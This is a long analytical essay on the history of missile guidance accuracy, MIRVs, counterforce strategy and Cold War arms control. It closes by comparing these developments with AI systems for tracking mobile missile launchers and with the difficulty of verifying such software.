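Early forecasts were too pessimistic about guidance technology. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee that nobody knew how to build an intercontinental rocket that could hit a city, and that nobody would for a very long time. The Soviet Union flew an ICBM less than twelve years later. In the late 1940s the physicist George Gamow objected that instruments in a moving vehicle could not distinguish gravity from the vehicle's own acceleration, and so could not determine which way was down. In 1953 Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology flew a bomber across the United States on inertial navigation, which largely answered the objection for aircraft.

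ICBMs arrived sooner partly because they did not at first have to be very accurate. In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the Air Force to relax its accuracy requirement for the Atlas missile from about 1,500 feet to two nautical miles or more, because hydrogen bombs were powerful enough to destroy their targets despite the larger miss.

By the 1970s, American officials feared that large Soviet missiles, if accurate enough, could destroy most of the Minuteman force, a danger that MIRVs increased. Zwart (1986), in *Modernizing Strategic Nuclear Forces*, traced how this fear affected the MX, the planned replacement. Officials wanted it to survive an attack and to destroy Soviet silos quickly. After a decade of argument over where to put 200 of these missiles, the government settled on 50 in existing silos. The most threatening American ICBM was therefore in silos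 that the Soviet Union could target, which gave both sides a reason to fire early.

Schlesinger argued in 1974 that a president needed choices between doing nothing and destroying Soviet cities, and that precise strikes on military targets would make American threats more believable. According to Zwart, critics replied that a president with such choices would be more likely to use nuclear weapons, and that a limited exchange would soon become an all-out nuclear war. Nobody has fought a limited nuclear war, so neither prediction has been tested.

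Warhead yields fell as accuracy improved. An accurate enough warhead can destroy a silo by exploding high enough to avoid most fallout. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that a disarming strike need no longer kill millions of people. If leaders believed this, accuracy could make a first strike more likely by weakening the moral and political objections to it, even if the strike destroyed no more missiles than before.

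### MacKenzie on why missiles became accurate

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that CEP fell steadily because laboratories, armed services and officials wanted greater accuracy, secured money for it and convinced one another that it was coming. His history drew on interviews with many of the engineers involved. He disputed the idea that the fall followed a law of technical progress, and held that predictions of further progress helped to bring it about.

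His best evidence comes from organizations that had priorities other than greater accuracy. The Navy designed Polaris mainly to threaten cities, for which a CEP of several kilometers was good enough, while the Air Force sought the accuracy to hit Soviet forces. Airlines also bought inertial navigation systems, but once the systems were accurate enough for an ocean crossing, manufacturers competed on cost and reliability.

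Zwart describes how similar interests influenced the MX. Some planners wanted the Air Force and Navy to save money by sharing booster stages. The Air Force chose a missile 92 inches wide, too large for a Trident submarine's tubes. The Air Force had reason to resist a common design. Accuracy and yield were among the few advantages ICBMs still had over submarines, and an accurate Navy missile might take over the ICBMs' mission.

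The Soviet Union had very different institutions from the United States, yet it too built increasingly accurate missiles. This limits MacKenzie's argument, because it suggests that the rivalry pushed both countries the same way. Even so, governments could have slowed the trend. Few customers outside the armed forces needed gyroscopes of that quality, so development might well have stopped without military money. AI is harder to slow in this way, because companies would keep improving image recognition even if every defense ministry stopped funding it.

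### Lieber and Press on a disarming strike

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known case that accuracy now threatens whole arsenals. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), they used standard unclassified formulas to model a surprise American attack on Russia. They assigned the most accurate warheads to the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones to the forces that could react soonest. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. That result held in separate tests in which American weapons were 20% less accurate than assumed, American weapons were only 70% reliable, or Russian silos were 50% harder. The article does not report a test combining all three.

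The result depended heavily on surprise, with most of Russia's submarines in port, most of its mobile missiles in their garrisons, and a gap in its radar coverage facing the Pacific. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, challenged these premises in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006). He cited some evidence that up to a quarter of the mobile missiles were supposed to be in the field in normal times, and he thought the radar gap was smaller than it looked. More importantly, he argued, Moscow expected a period of tension before any attack and would use it to disperse its forces.

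Lieber and Press largely accepted the last point. In their reply on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces site, they agreed that an attack out of the blue was very unlikely, and they had written elsewhere that a strike on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. This is a large concession, because forces would probably already be on alert in a crisis. But they also warned that if a state must rush its missiles out of their garrisons to protect them, its rival may see this as preparation for an attack and strike while the missiles are still exposed.

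In the Pentagon's official reply, in *Nuclear Exchange* (2006), Assistant Secretary of Defense Peter Flory charged that the essay contained serious errors and denied that the United States was deliberately building counterforce capability. Podvig, despite his own objections, concluded in *Nuclear primacy again* (2006) that Lieber and Press had answered Flory well, since a capability exists whatever its builders intended.

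Their 2017 article shifted attention from Russia's weakness to the technology. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their own summary of the article, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017. Before the article was published, Inside Science gave the later figure as 80%. If an attacker sent two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead had an independent chance of success, about 166 silos would survive at 9%, eight at 80% and two at 90%.

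Accuracy also helps with a problem called fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that an inaccurate warhead could miss the silo and still spoil the follow-up shot. If accurate warheads fail only by not arriving or not exploding, a second warhead can make up for the failure.

The Cold War record gives some reason to doubt that a state capable of a disarming first strike would launch one. By Lieber and Press's own account, the United States had a usable first-strike capability in the 1950s, before it had any accurate long-range missiles, because Soviet forces were few and exposed. It lost that capability in the early 1960s, and neither superpower came close to one again during the Cold War, because larger and better-hidden arsenals more than offset improvements in accuracy. Ludvik adds that stronger states considered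 disarming attacks on small nuclear powers in several crises but never carried one out.

Tom Sauer went further in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), an exchange with Lieber and Press. He argued that even one accurate, invulnerable weapon would deter an attack, so neither Russia nor China was likely to respond much to American superiority. Press had predicted in 2006 that Russia's reaction would be restrained and China's much more vigorous, and he was closer on China. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) described China as on track to double its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years. China had also built about 300 new silos by then. That would be an odd choice if silos are indefensible, but each one forces an attacker to use one or two warheads, and its missile can launch on warning. The timing of the buildup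 is consistent with Press's argument but doesn't prove it, because Beijing has not explained why it is expanding its arsenal.

### The fuze on American submarine warheads

A recent American upgrade raised the chance of destroying a silo without changing the CEP. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) analyzes a new fuze on the W76, a 100-kiloton warhead that makes up more than half of those on American submarines. The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly too far would pass over the silo and explode beyond it.

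The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometers up, before the air slows it much. If the warhead is higher than planned, it would overshoot, so the fuze sets it off earlier, while it is still above the target. Planners also move the aim point about one CEP beyond the silo so that more errors are overshoots, which the fuze can correct. Kristensen and colleagues quote a description of the fuze's 1980s predecessor as an early use of artificial intelligence in a weapon, though few people today would call such a calculation AI.

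A warhead with the old fuze had about a 50% chance of destroying a silo able to withstand 10,000 pounds per square inch. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the new fuze raises this to 86%. Three warheads with the old fuze would together have had about an 88% chance, which is why Kristensen and colleagues say the new fuze roughly tripled the force's killing power. Assigning two warheads to each of Russia's 136 silos would take 272 of the 506 W76 warheads then deployed.

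Russia might still be able to retaliate after that attack. If each warhead has an 86% chance of destroying its target silo and failures are independent, two or three silos would survive on average. If one warhead in ten also malfunctioned, about seven would survive. Some Russian silo missiles carry up to ten warheads, so even a few survivors could destroy many cities, even without Russia's submarines and mobile missiles.

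Officials have disputed that the fuze adds anything. The agency that builds American warheads maintains that the refurbishment "does not provide new military capabilities", according to Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017). The same article cites Pentagon budget documents for 2016 that describe the fuze as providing an efficient ability to destroy hard targets. A commentary in Defense One (2022) rejected a newspaper's claim that new fuzes would roughly double that ability, noting that they do not raise a weapon's yield or give planners a new list of targets. Both points are true, but neither affects the analysis, which depends on where the warhead explodes.

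It is harder to tell whether the change affected Russian behavior. Kristensen and colleagues concede that Russian officials already expected to lose their silos to American ICBMs, and that no competent president would order a surprise attack. They worry more about how little time Russia would have to respond. Submarines can fire from closer in, and they estimate that Moscow might have only seven to ten minutes of warning, which could push Russia to let lower-level commanders order a launch. John Harvey, a former senior Pentagon official, told the Center for Public Integrity that some heightened fear of a preemptive attack already exists, but it is hard to know whether more such weapons would make an adversary launch by mistake.

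Russia also fears non-nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a growing conviction in Moscow, which it calls "paranoid," that American precision weapons could strike first and missile defenses could stop the surviving Russian missiles.

### Why finding a mobile launcher is harder than hitting it

A silo does not move. Once satellites had mapped the silos, accuracy was the main obstacle to destroying them, and AI would add little. For a road-mobile missile, the order is reversed. The launcher is a large truck that a nuclear explosion can disable from kilometers away, so a CEP of 100 meters is hardly better than one of 300. The attacker has to complete a chain of other steps:

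1. A satellite, aircraft or ground sensor must observe the place where the launcher is.
2. An analyst or a program must recognize it among other vehicles.
3. The attacker must keep track of it, or find it again after it disappears into a tunnel or forest.
4. The position must reach a commander, who must decide to fire, and then the weapon's crew.
5. The weapon must arrive before the launcher has moved too far.

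AI could help most with recognizing and tracking launchers, but even a very good program would miss some and raise false alarms. Suppose 50 launchers are on the roads with 100,000 other trucks, and the program recognizes 95% of launchers but mistakes one ordinary truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would flag about 48 launchers and 100 other trucks. Further checks could remove many of the false alarms, but they take time, and a defender can add decoys. If each detection were independent, the chance of catching all 50 launchers at once would be under 8%. For a country with only ten launchers, the chance of catching them all would be about 60%.

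Any delay between detecting a launcher and striking it increases the number of warheads the attacker needs, because the area in which the launcher might be grows with the square of the delay. RAND's estimate of five 100-kiloton warheads per launcher allowed for ten minutes of movement. If recognizing the launcher and ordering the attack takes ten minutes on top of a ten-minute flight, the attacker needs about 20 warheads. If AI saves five of those minutes, the attacker needs about 11. Perfect recognition and an instant decision would reduce the number to five. Reducing it further would require a faster or closer weapon, or one that can steer toward a moving target.

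An attacker with enough warheads could try to destroy mobile launchers without finding them. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that 125 warheads could set fire to about 8,000 square miles of the Russian forest where mobile missiles might hide. Such an attack would be far from the limited, low-casualty strike that accurate guidance is supposed to allow.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition controlled the sky over Iraq but still struggled to find mobile Scud missiles. A postwar survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Lieber and Press think that radar satellites, drones and faster data processing have made hiding much harder since then, though they acknowledge in their summary that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". They also studied how well modern sensors could cover North Korea's roads. As Ludvik points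 out, they say in a footnote that those results do not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia or China.

Even in North Korea, which should therefore be one of the easier cases, finding a missile base is useful but does not locate its launchers in wartime. Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, used satellite images to identify an undeclared base near the Chinese border that probably houses six to nine ICBMs and their launchers (CSIS, 2025). But according to Live Science's *Satellite Images Reveal North Korea's Missile Program Is Very Much Alive*, North Korean plans call for launchers to leave their tunnels, fire from roadside clearings and move on. Outside analysts also disagree about the size of the force. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) questions an estimate of at most ten deployed ICBMs, partly because official photographs suggest that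 the country has more launchers than that.

Past gains in missile accuracy are a poor guide to how fast AI tracking will improve. Missile engineers worked against gravity and mechanical error, which did not change in response to their success. But people who hide launchers can change their routes, build decoys and stay under cover once they learn what the other side's software can recognize.

### Evidence that could settle the question

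The best evidence on the effect of accurate guidance would be records of what leaders said in crises. If accuracy made a first strike more tempting, leaders in those records should give more thought to striking first, or to firing before they lost their missiles, as their estimates of silo vulnerability rose. Changes in alert levels would also help, especially if Russia or China shortened its launch procedures soon after an American improvement in accuracy and cited that improvement as the reason in internal documents. A larger arsenal alone would be evidence that accuracy affected the arms race, but not that it made leaders more willing to strike.

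The most useful test of AI would be an exercise in which one team hides real launchers over a large area, with decoys and ordinary traffic, while another tries to track them all for several days. The exercise should measure the share of launchers that the searchers can locate at the same moment, precisely enough to hit them after a real weapon's flight time. In a force of 50, an average of 95% would still leave two or three launchers that the searchers couldn't target. The hiding team should then study how the software found its launchers and try again in a second round.

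## Did multiple-warhead missiles destabilize as predicted?

Accurate guidance would have threatened silos much less if every missile had carried a single warhead, because an attacker would have had to use at least one missile for each one it destroyed. With MIRVs, one missile could destroy several. In 1969, critics of MIRVs correctly told Congress that warhead numbers would multiply. They expected silos to become vulnerable sooner than they did, and they were too pessimistic about arms control. Their gravest prediction, that MIRVs would tempt a government to strike first, is the hardest to judge because no government has launched such a strike.

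### How one missile attacks several targets

The first multiple-warhead missiles dropped a cluster of warheads around one target. A MIRV can send its warheads to different targets because it has an extra powered stage, called the "bus", between the main rocket and the warheads. After the main engines burn out, the bus coasts through space, using its own guidance system and small thrusters to adjust its speed and direction until its path leads to the first target. It then releases a warhead, which has no engine and continues along that path. The bus backs away, changes its velocity slightly and releases the next warhead toward another target.

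On a 10,000-kilometer flight, a velocity change of only 20 meters per second moves the point of impact by about 120 kilometers. The bus has little fuel, so its targets must all lie within a limited area, called the missile's footprint.

The bus grew out of the space program. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarizes a once-classified history that Daniel Buchonnet wrote at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in 1976. Buchonnet traced the idea to 1962, when designers had both small hydrogen bombs and upper stages that could put several satellites into different orbits. In 1966 the Pentagon decided to enlarge the third stage of the Minuteman missile so that it could lift three warheads and a bus. Each warhead yielded about 170 kilotons, compared with 1.2 megatons for the single warhead on the first Minuteman.

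### Why several warheads favor the attacker

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 silos holding one missile apiece, and a warhead has a 75% chance of destroying the silo it attacks. If one side sends two warheads at each of the other's silos, both fail only 6.25% of the time, so each silo has about a 94% chance of being destroyed.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
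| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Silos destroyed | 469 | 937 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 333 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 531 | 63 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses its whole force to attack 500 silos and leaves the victim better armed than itself. With three warheads per missile, it can attack all 1,000 silos and still have about 1,000 warheads, while the victim has fewer than 200.

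More generally, let each missile carry *m* warheads, let the attacker send *n* at each silo, and let *p* be the chance that one warhead succeeds. The attacker destroys more missiles than it fires if:

m × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) > n

If *m* is 1, this condition can never be met, however accurate the missile. If the attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 75% chance of destroying it, the condition is met once each missile carries three warheads. If the chance is only 20%, each missile must carry six. MIRVs therefore became much more threatening once guidance had improved.

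The calculation covers only missiles in silos. A victim with 63 missiles left on land may have hundreds more on submarines, and it may fire its silo missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. The calculation therefore shows when an attack would improve the balance of land-based missiles, but not whether the attack would make sense.

### The 1969 forecasts

The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) is the fullest record of what people expected. A subcommittee under Clement Zablocki heard 15 witnesses that summer. At the time, the United States was flight-testing MIRVs but had not deployed any, and 113 members of the House had sponsored resolutions for a joint freeze with the Soviet Union.

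John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, argued that American MIRVs would be stabilizing. The Soviet Union was building a missile defense system around Moscow, and one of its large nuclear interceptors might destroy a whole cluster of warheads. Spreading the warheads out would ensure that enough got through to retaliate. As a general test, Foster proposed that a weapon is stabilizing if it helps a force survive an attack or penetrate defenses, and destabilizing if it can destroy the other side's missiles or intercept them. American MIRVs passed because their warheads were small. A MIRV on the Soviet SS-9, a much larger missile, would fail if the Soviets aimed it at Minuteman silos.

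Foster's test depends on a weapon's capabilities, which could change. The subcommittee noted that other defense officials had spoken of making the Poseidon submarine missile accurate enough for "hard targets", such as silos. The Livermore history gives further grounds for doubt. According to the National Security Archive, Buchonnet listed a better first-strike capability among the expected benefits of MIRVs and acknowledged that they had probably contributed to the arms race.

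The critics didn't question whether MIRVs would work. They made five main predictions:

1. The number of warheads would rise severalfold in a very short time.
2. Both governments would feel pressure to adopt "fire on warning" policies.
3. Both would have much more reason to strike first in a crisis.
4. Accurate MIRVs would in time make silo-based missiles nearly obsolete as second-strike weapons.
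5. Arms control would become virtually impossible without on-site inspections, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse.

The subcommittee largely agreed with them but used softer language, saying that MIRVs "may" increase the temptation to strike first and "could well" set off a costly arms race. It urged the government to seek a freeze at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which were about to begin.

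There was little time to ban MIRV tests. Radars and other sensors could observe a missile test, but satellites could not show how many warheads a deployed missile carried. Once one side had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, the other would have to assume that it was deploying them. The subcommittee called this the "point of no return" and found no firm evidence that either side had reached it, but American tests were due to end in June 1970. Some witnesses thought that the Soviet Union might cheat on a test ban, for example by releasing only one warhead from a missile built for several, or by testing inside clouds of radar-reflecting chaff.

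### Why SALT I left MIRVs free

Gerard Smith, who headed both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American delegation to SALT, wanted to ban MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) reconstructs the dispute from American archives. In the spring of 1969 Smith proposed that both countries "stop where we are" and give up MIRVs and missile defenses together. If the Soviets had no defenses to penetrate, the Pentagon would lose its main public argument for MIRVs.

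Smith's agency warned that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each SS-9, so that 400 missiles could send 3,200 accurate warheads at Minuteman. The forecast was good, though it put the date slightly too late. The SS-9's successor, the SS-18, began entering service with eight warheads in 1974.

President Nixon did not let Smith present the proposal. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep the American lead in technology. But Congress was pressing for a ban, so in April 1970 the White House proposed one that Kieninger believes was designed to be rejected. It banned testing and deployment but not production, and required on-site inspections. Moscow replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections. Each offer favored the side that made it, because the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviets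 had not begun, so a test ban would have preserved the American lead. An advisory committee under John McCloy, a veteran of several administrations, told Nixon that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors.

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 limited launchers but not warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 ICBMs and the United States 1,054. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that MIRVs still gave the United States a lead of about 5,900 warheads to 3,700. Kissinger told senators that this lead would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs too. He was right about total warheads, but within a few years the Soviet Union had more warheads on its ICBMs, which were then the missiles best suited to attacking silos.

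By March 1973 Kissinger was privately warning that even equal numbers of MIRVs would create "a first strike world again". In December 1974, after a tentative agreement at Vladivostok to cap each side at 1,320 launchers with MIRVs, he told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970.

Historians disagree about how seriously to take this regret. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, rejected it in the Arms Control Wonk post *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He argued that every important participant knew that warhead numbers would jump, silos would become vulnerable and the arms race would speed up. His earlier post there, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), cites a July 1970 memo in which Kissinger explained to Nixon how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American ICBMs. Kieninger agrees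 that the results were foreseeable but calls the decision a mistake. In his account, Nixon did not grasp how far a new weapon could determine later policy, and he and Kissinger both misjudged how fast the Soviets would catch up.

The memo makes it hard to believe that Kissinger had failed to think about the problem. He seems to have understood where MIRVs would lead but to have expected the American advantage to last longer, or to bring more in negotiations, than it did. He also had reasons to take the risk. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress would not pay for a matching American buildup. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary at the time, later defended MIRVs as a fairly cheap way to ensure that more warheads survived a first strike.

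Even if the United States had sought a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, it might not have gotten one. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger, called the refusal to seek a ban the key decision in the history of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and tight limits on missile defense, and then persuaded Moscow to agree. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether the Soviet leaders would have accepted Smith's plan.

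### How far warhead numbers rose

The prediction about warhead numbers is the easiest to check. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) lists Soviet deployments by missile type and year, based on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who advised on the defense industry. Multiplying the number of missiles of each type by the warheads each one carried gives the Soviet totals below. A cluster of warheads that can attack only one target counts as a single warhead.

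| Year | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet ICBM warheads (approx.) | American ICBM warheads (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,254 | 1,250 | 1,100 |
| 1975 | 1,264 | 1,700 | 2,150 |
| 1980 | 1,398 | 5,450 | 2,150 |
| 1985 | 1,397 | 6,100 | 2,100 |
| 1990 | 1,398 | 6,300 | 2,450 |

The critics were right about the size and speed of the increase in warheads. In twenty years the Soviet Union increased its ICBMs by about 11% and their warheads fivefold, with most of the growth between 1975 and 1980. The United States put most of its new warheads on submarines. It had 656 submarine missiles in 1969 and only 568 in 1983, but those 568 carried about 5,000 warheads.

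A MIRV ban alongside SALT I would probably have kept warhead numbers far lower, because that agreement capped launchers in 1972 and so limited how many more missiles each country could have built instead. The United States kept deploying MIRVs even though the treaty limiting missile defenses, signed at the same summit as SALT I, had removed most of Foster's original reason for them.

American intelligence agencies often expected even more Soviet warheads than were built. In 1974 they estimated that Soviet ICBMs would carry between about 7,000 and 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. In 1981 and 1982 they predicted about 10,000 by 1988. According to Podvig, Soviet planners had decided around 1970 to reach 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and then stop, which is close to what they did. He attributes the scale of the program mainly to bureaucratic momentum, including a wish to satisfy several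 design bureaus.

### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s, a common American estimate was that 210 Soviet ICBMs would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American ICBMs. As in the example of 1,000 silos, 210 missiles with ten warheads each provide two warheads for every Minuteman silo. Lambeth (1975), in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, had already judged that a credible disarming strike against Minuteman was within Soviet reach.

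The fear was also about what would follow the attack. After losing its ICBMs, the United States would still have submarine missiles, but these were too inaccurate to destroy silos. A president could use them against Soviet cities, knowing that the remaining Soviet missiles would then destroy American cities. Moscow might expect the president to back down and so take greater risks elsewhere, even if it never fired. Those who feared this called the period until new American missiles arrived in the mid-to-late 1980s the "window of vulnerability". *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that Kissinger gave the idea some support but points out that no Soviet authority had ever endorsed it.

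The Kataev papers indicate that the Soviet missiles were much less capable than Americans believed. American agencies estimated that the improved SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 of the late 1970s had a CEP (the radius within which half the warheads should land) of about 220 to 280 meters. Soviet planners, working from test flights, put it at 350 to 400 meters. If a warhead can destroy a silo from 300 meters away, two warheads have a calculated 86% chance of destroying it with a CEP of 250 meters, but only 58% with 380 meters. If two warheads were aimed at each of 1,000 silos, about 420 silos would survive instead of 140.

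Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier. Moscow did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 meters until 1983, and they did not enter service until 1988. Test flights covered only about 6,300 kilometers, while a wartime flight would have covered 8,000 to 9,000, so accuracy in wartime may have been worse.

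Americans also overestimated how well the Soviet missiles were protected. Their estimates of the pressure that Soviet silos could withstand started at 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest silos could withstand about 1,500, and roughly 40% of all Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150. In 1978, American analysts thought that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that about 300 would have been available for retaliation, and that the number was falling.

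Podvig also concludes that Soviet leaders wanted a force for retaliation, not a first strike. He points to their spending on mobile missiles, warning systems and equipment that could work after a nearby nuclear explosion, and to their decision not to deploy a far more accurate guided warhead. This part of his argument is weaker than the technical part, since a government planning to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive. Still, the decision not to deploy the guided warhead is good evidence, because a country set on destroying silos would have had strong reasons to finish it.

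The belief influenced American weapons programs even though it was wrong. The Pentagon's 1983 edition of *Soviet Military Power* described the latest SS-18s and SS-19s as "the world's most lethal ICBMs". Fear of these missiles helped justify the MX, the Trident II and Reagan's missile defense program. By the end of the 1980s, MX missiles gave the United States some of the counterforce capability that it had wrongly attributed to the Soviet Union.

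### The Scowcroft report

In January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to settle the argument over the MX missile. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) accepted that Soviet missiles could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos, but did not think this made a disarming attack possible. The Soviet Union would also have to destroy the American bombers, and the two attacks would interfere with each other.

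Soviet submarines could hit American bomber bases within minutes, but Soviet ICBMs took about half an hour to reach American silos. If the Soviets launched everything at once, the president would have more than a quarter of an hour after the nuclear explosions at the bomber bases to fire the American ICBMs. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that all the warheads landed together, the United States would detect the ICBM launch in time for most of the bombers on alert to escape. American submarines already at sea would survive in either case.

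For the longer term, the commission recommended a small ICBM with one warhead. This follows from the condition that *m* be greater than 1, because an attacker can't gain by using one or more warheads to destroy a silo that holds only one. The commission also criticized earlier agreements for limiting launchers, since a limit on missiles gives each side a reason to build large ones and put as many warheads on them as possible. It proposed limiting warheads instead.

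Its short-term advice seemed to be the opposite. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles, with ten warheads each, in existing silos, partly to give Moscow a reason to negotiate. Reagan endorsed the plan on April 19, 1983, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles, which made silos attractive targets. In the early 1990s it canceled the small missile, which was meant to make them unattractive.

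### Did MIRVs make leaders readier to fire?

The evidence on early launch partly supports the critics. During the 1970s the Soviet Union built warning radars, satellites and an automated command system that would allow it to fire while under attack. The satellites began limited operation in 1978 and full service in 1982. But work on the command system had started in the late 1960s, before the United States deployed MIRVs, so MIRVs can explain only some of the Soviet effort.

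In the United States, the Scowcroft commission's reassurance depended partly on the president being able to fire within about fifteen minutes of the first explosions. Its members insisted that this would be "launch after attack" and not launch on warning. The two differ because a false alarm does not produce nuclear explosions, but vulnerable silos had still made a quick decision part of the case for deterrence.

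MIRVs were predicted to increase the incentive to strike first. The exchange calculation confirms that they made an attack on silos more effective, but because of submarines and bombers, a full war would still have been disastrous for the attacker. The prediction remains unproven without evidence that a leader seriously considered attacking because of MIRVs. Silo-based missiles did not become obsolete either, and the United States, Russia and China all still have them, though each also keeps missiles at sea.

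### Counting warheads that nobody can see

Negotiators found a way to limit MIRVs before they had inspectors to count warheads. Under SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, any missile of a type that either side had tested with MIRVs counted as having them, regardless of how many warheads it actually carried. The treaty also limited the number of warheads per missile, to a maximum of ten on an ICBM. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite and use other sensors to observe how many warheads a missile released in tests. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both countries broadly observed its limits until 1986.

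The critics' assumption that Moscow would refuse inspections held for almost two decades, until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. START I, signed in 1991, let inspectors check that a missile had no more than the declared number of warheads. Under New START, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. In 1969 the subcommittee had doubted that even the United States would permit such a procedure. The prediction that MIRVs would make arms control virtually impossible was therefore fairly accurate for the 1970s but failed after a political change that few people expected.

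START II came closest to undoing the 1970 decision. The treaty, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on ICBMs and reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads. Many Russian legislators opposed it because Russia relied mainly on large ICBMs, while the United States could keep several warheads on each submarine missile. Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles just to stay near the limit.

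The US Senate approved START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, in 1996. Russia's parliament waited until 2000 and made its approval conditional on the survival of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which MIRVs were originally meant to overcome. The United States left the 1972 treaty on June 13, 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day.

### MIRVs since the end of New START

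The United States finished removing the extra warheads from its Minuteman missiles in 2014. It kept several on each Trident missile, and it can put some back on Minuteman. In November 2024 the Air Force tested a Minuteman III with more than one reentry vehicle. A bipartisan commission appointed by Congress had recommended in 2023 that the Pentagon plan to deploy the next ICBM, the Sentinel, with MIRVs. Satam (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Tests Mk21A Reentry Vehicle for Sentinel ICBM*, reported an October test of the vehicle that will carry the Sentinel's warhead and a first missile flight planned for 2027. The Air Force expects to field the Sentinel in the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

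Russia has MIRVs on its Yars ICBMs, on older silo-based missiles and on its submarine-launched missiles. China put them on some of its silo-based DF-5 missiles by 2015, and American officials believe its mobile DF-41 can carry them too. India first tested an Agni-V missile with MIRVs in March 2024. Pakistan has tested the Ababeel, a missile it says is designed to carry them.

For a small nuclear power, the danger of MIRVs depends heavily on where it puts the missiles. Suppose a country has 100 warheads. If it puts five on each of 20 silo-based missiles, an attacker whose warheads each have a 75% chance of destroying a silo, as in the earlier example, would need only 40 warheads, two per silo, to destroy about 94% of the force. If it puts one on each of 100 missiles in separate silos, the attacker would need 200 for the same result. MIRVs on mobile launchers or submarines are less tempting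 targets if the attacker cannot find them. Chinese and Indian planners may also value MIRVs, as Foster did, for getting through missile defenses.

Since New START expired, the United States and Russia have had no legal right to inspect each other's warheads. Trump, Xi and Putin announced no plans for arms control talks at their November 2026 summit, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reported that China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller.

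### What AI shares with MIRVs

MIRVs were a cheap way to multiply a force, because one rocket could carry several warheads. AI software is even cheaper to multiply. Once a program can recognize mobile launchers, a government can run thousands of copies for the cost of the computers. But the extra copies don't give it more satellites or weapons. MIRVs also favored the attacker because one missile could destroy more than one missile. Software that finds launchers doesn't create that advantage, because an attacker must still send at least one weapon, and probably several, against each launcher it finds.

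AI resembles MIRVs more closely in being hard to inspect. Satellite images can't show the warheads under a nose cone or the software in a command center. Software is harder to verify than warheads, though. Inspectors can count warheads, and adding them to a large missile force takes months or years, whereas a government could show inspectors one version of a program and install another after they left.

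The window of vulnerability episode suggests how a rival might respond to this uncertainty. American officials could count Soviet missiles and had watched them fly, yet they overestimated the missiles' accuracy and spent heavily on a response. They would have had even less evidence to judge software by. This supports Geist and Lohn's argument that belief in a tracking system may matter as much as its performance, at least for the arms race. It is weaker evidence about crises, because the United States responded by buying weapons rather than using them.

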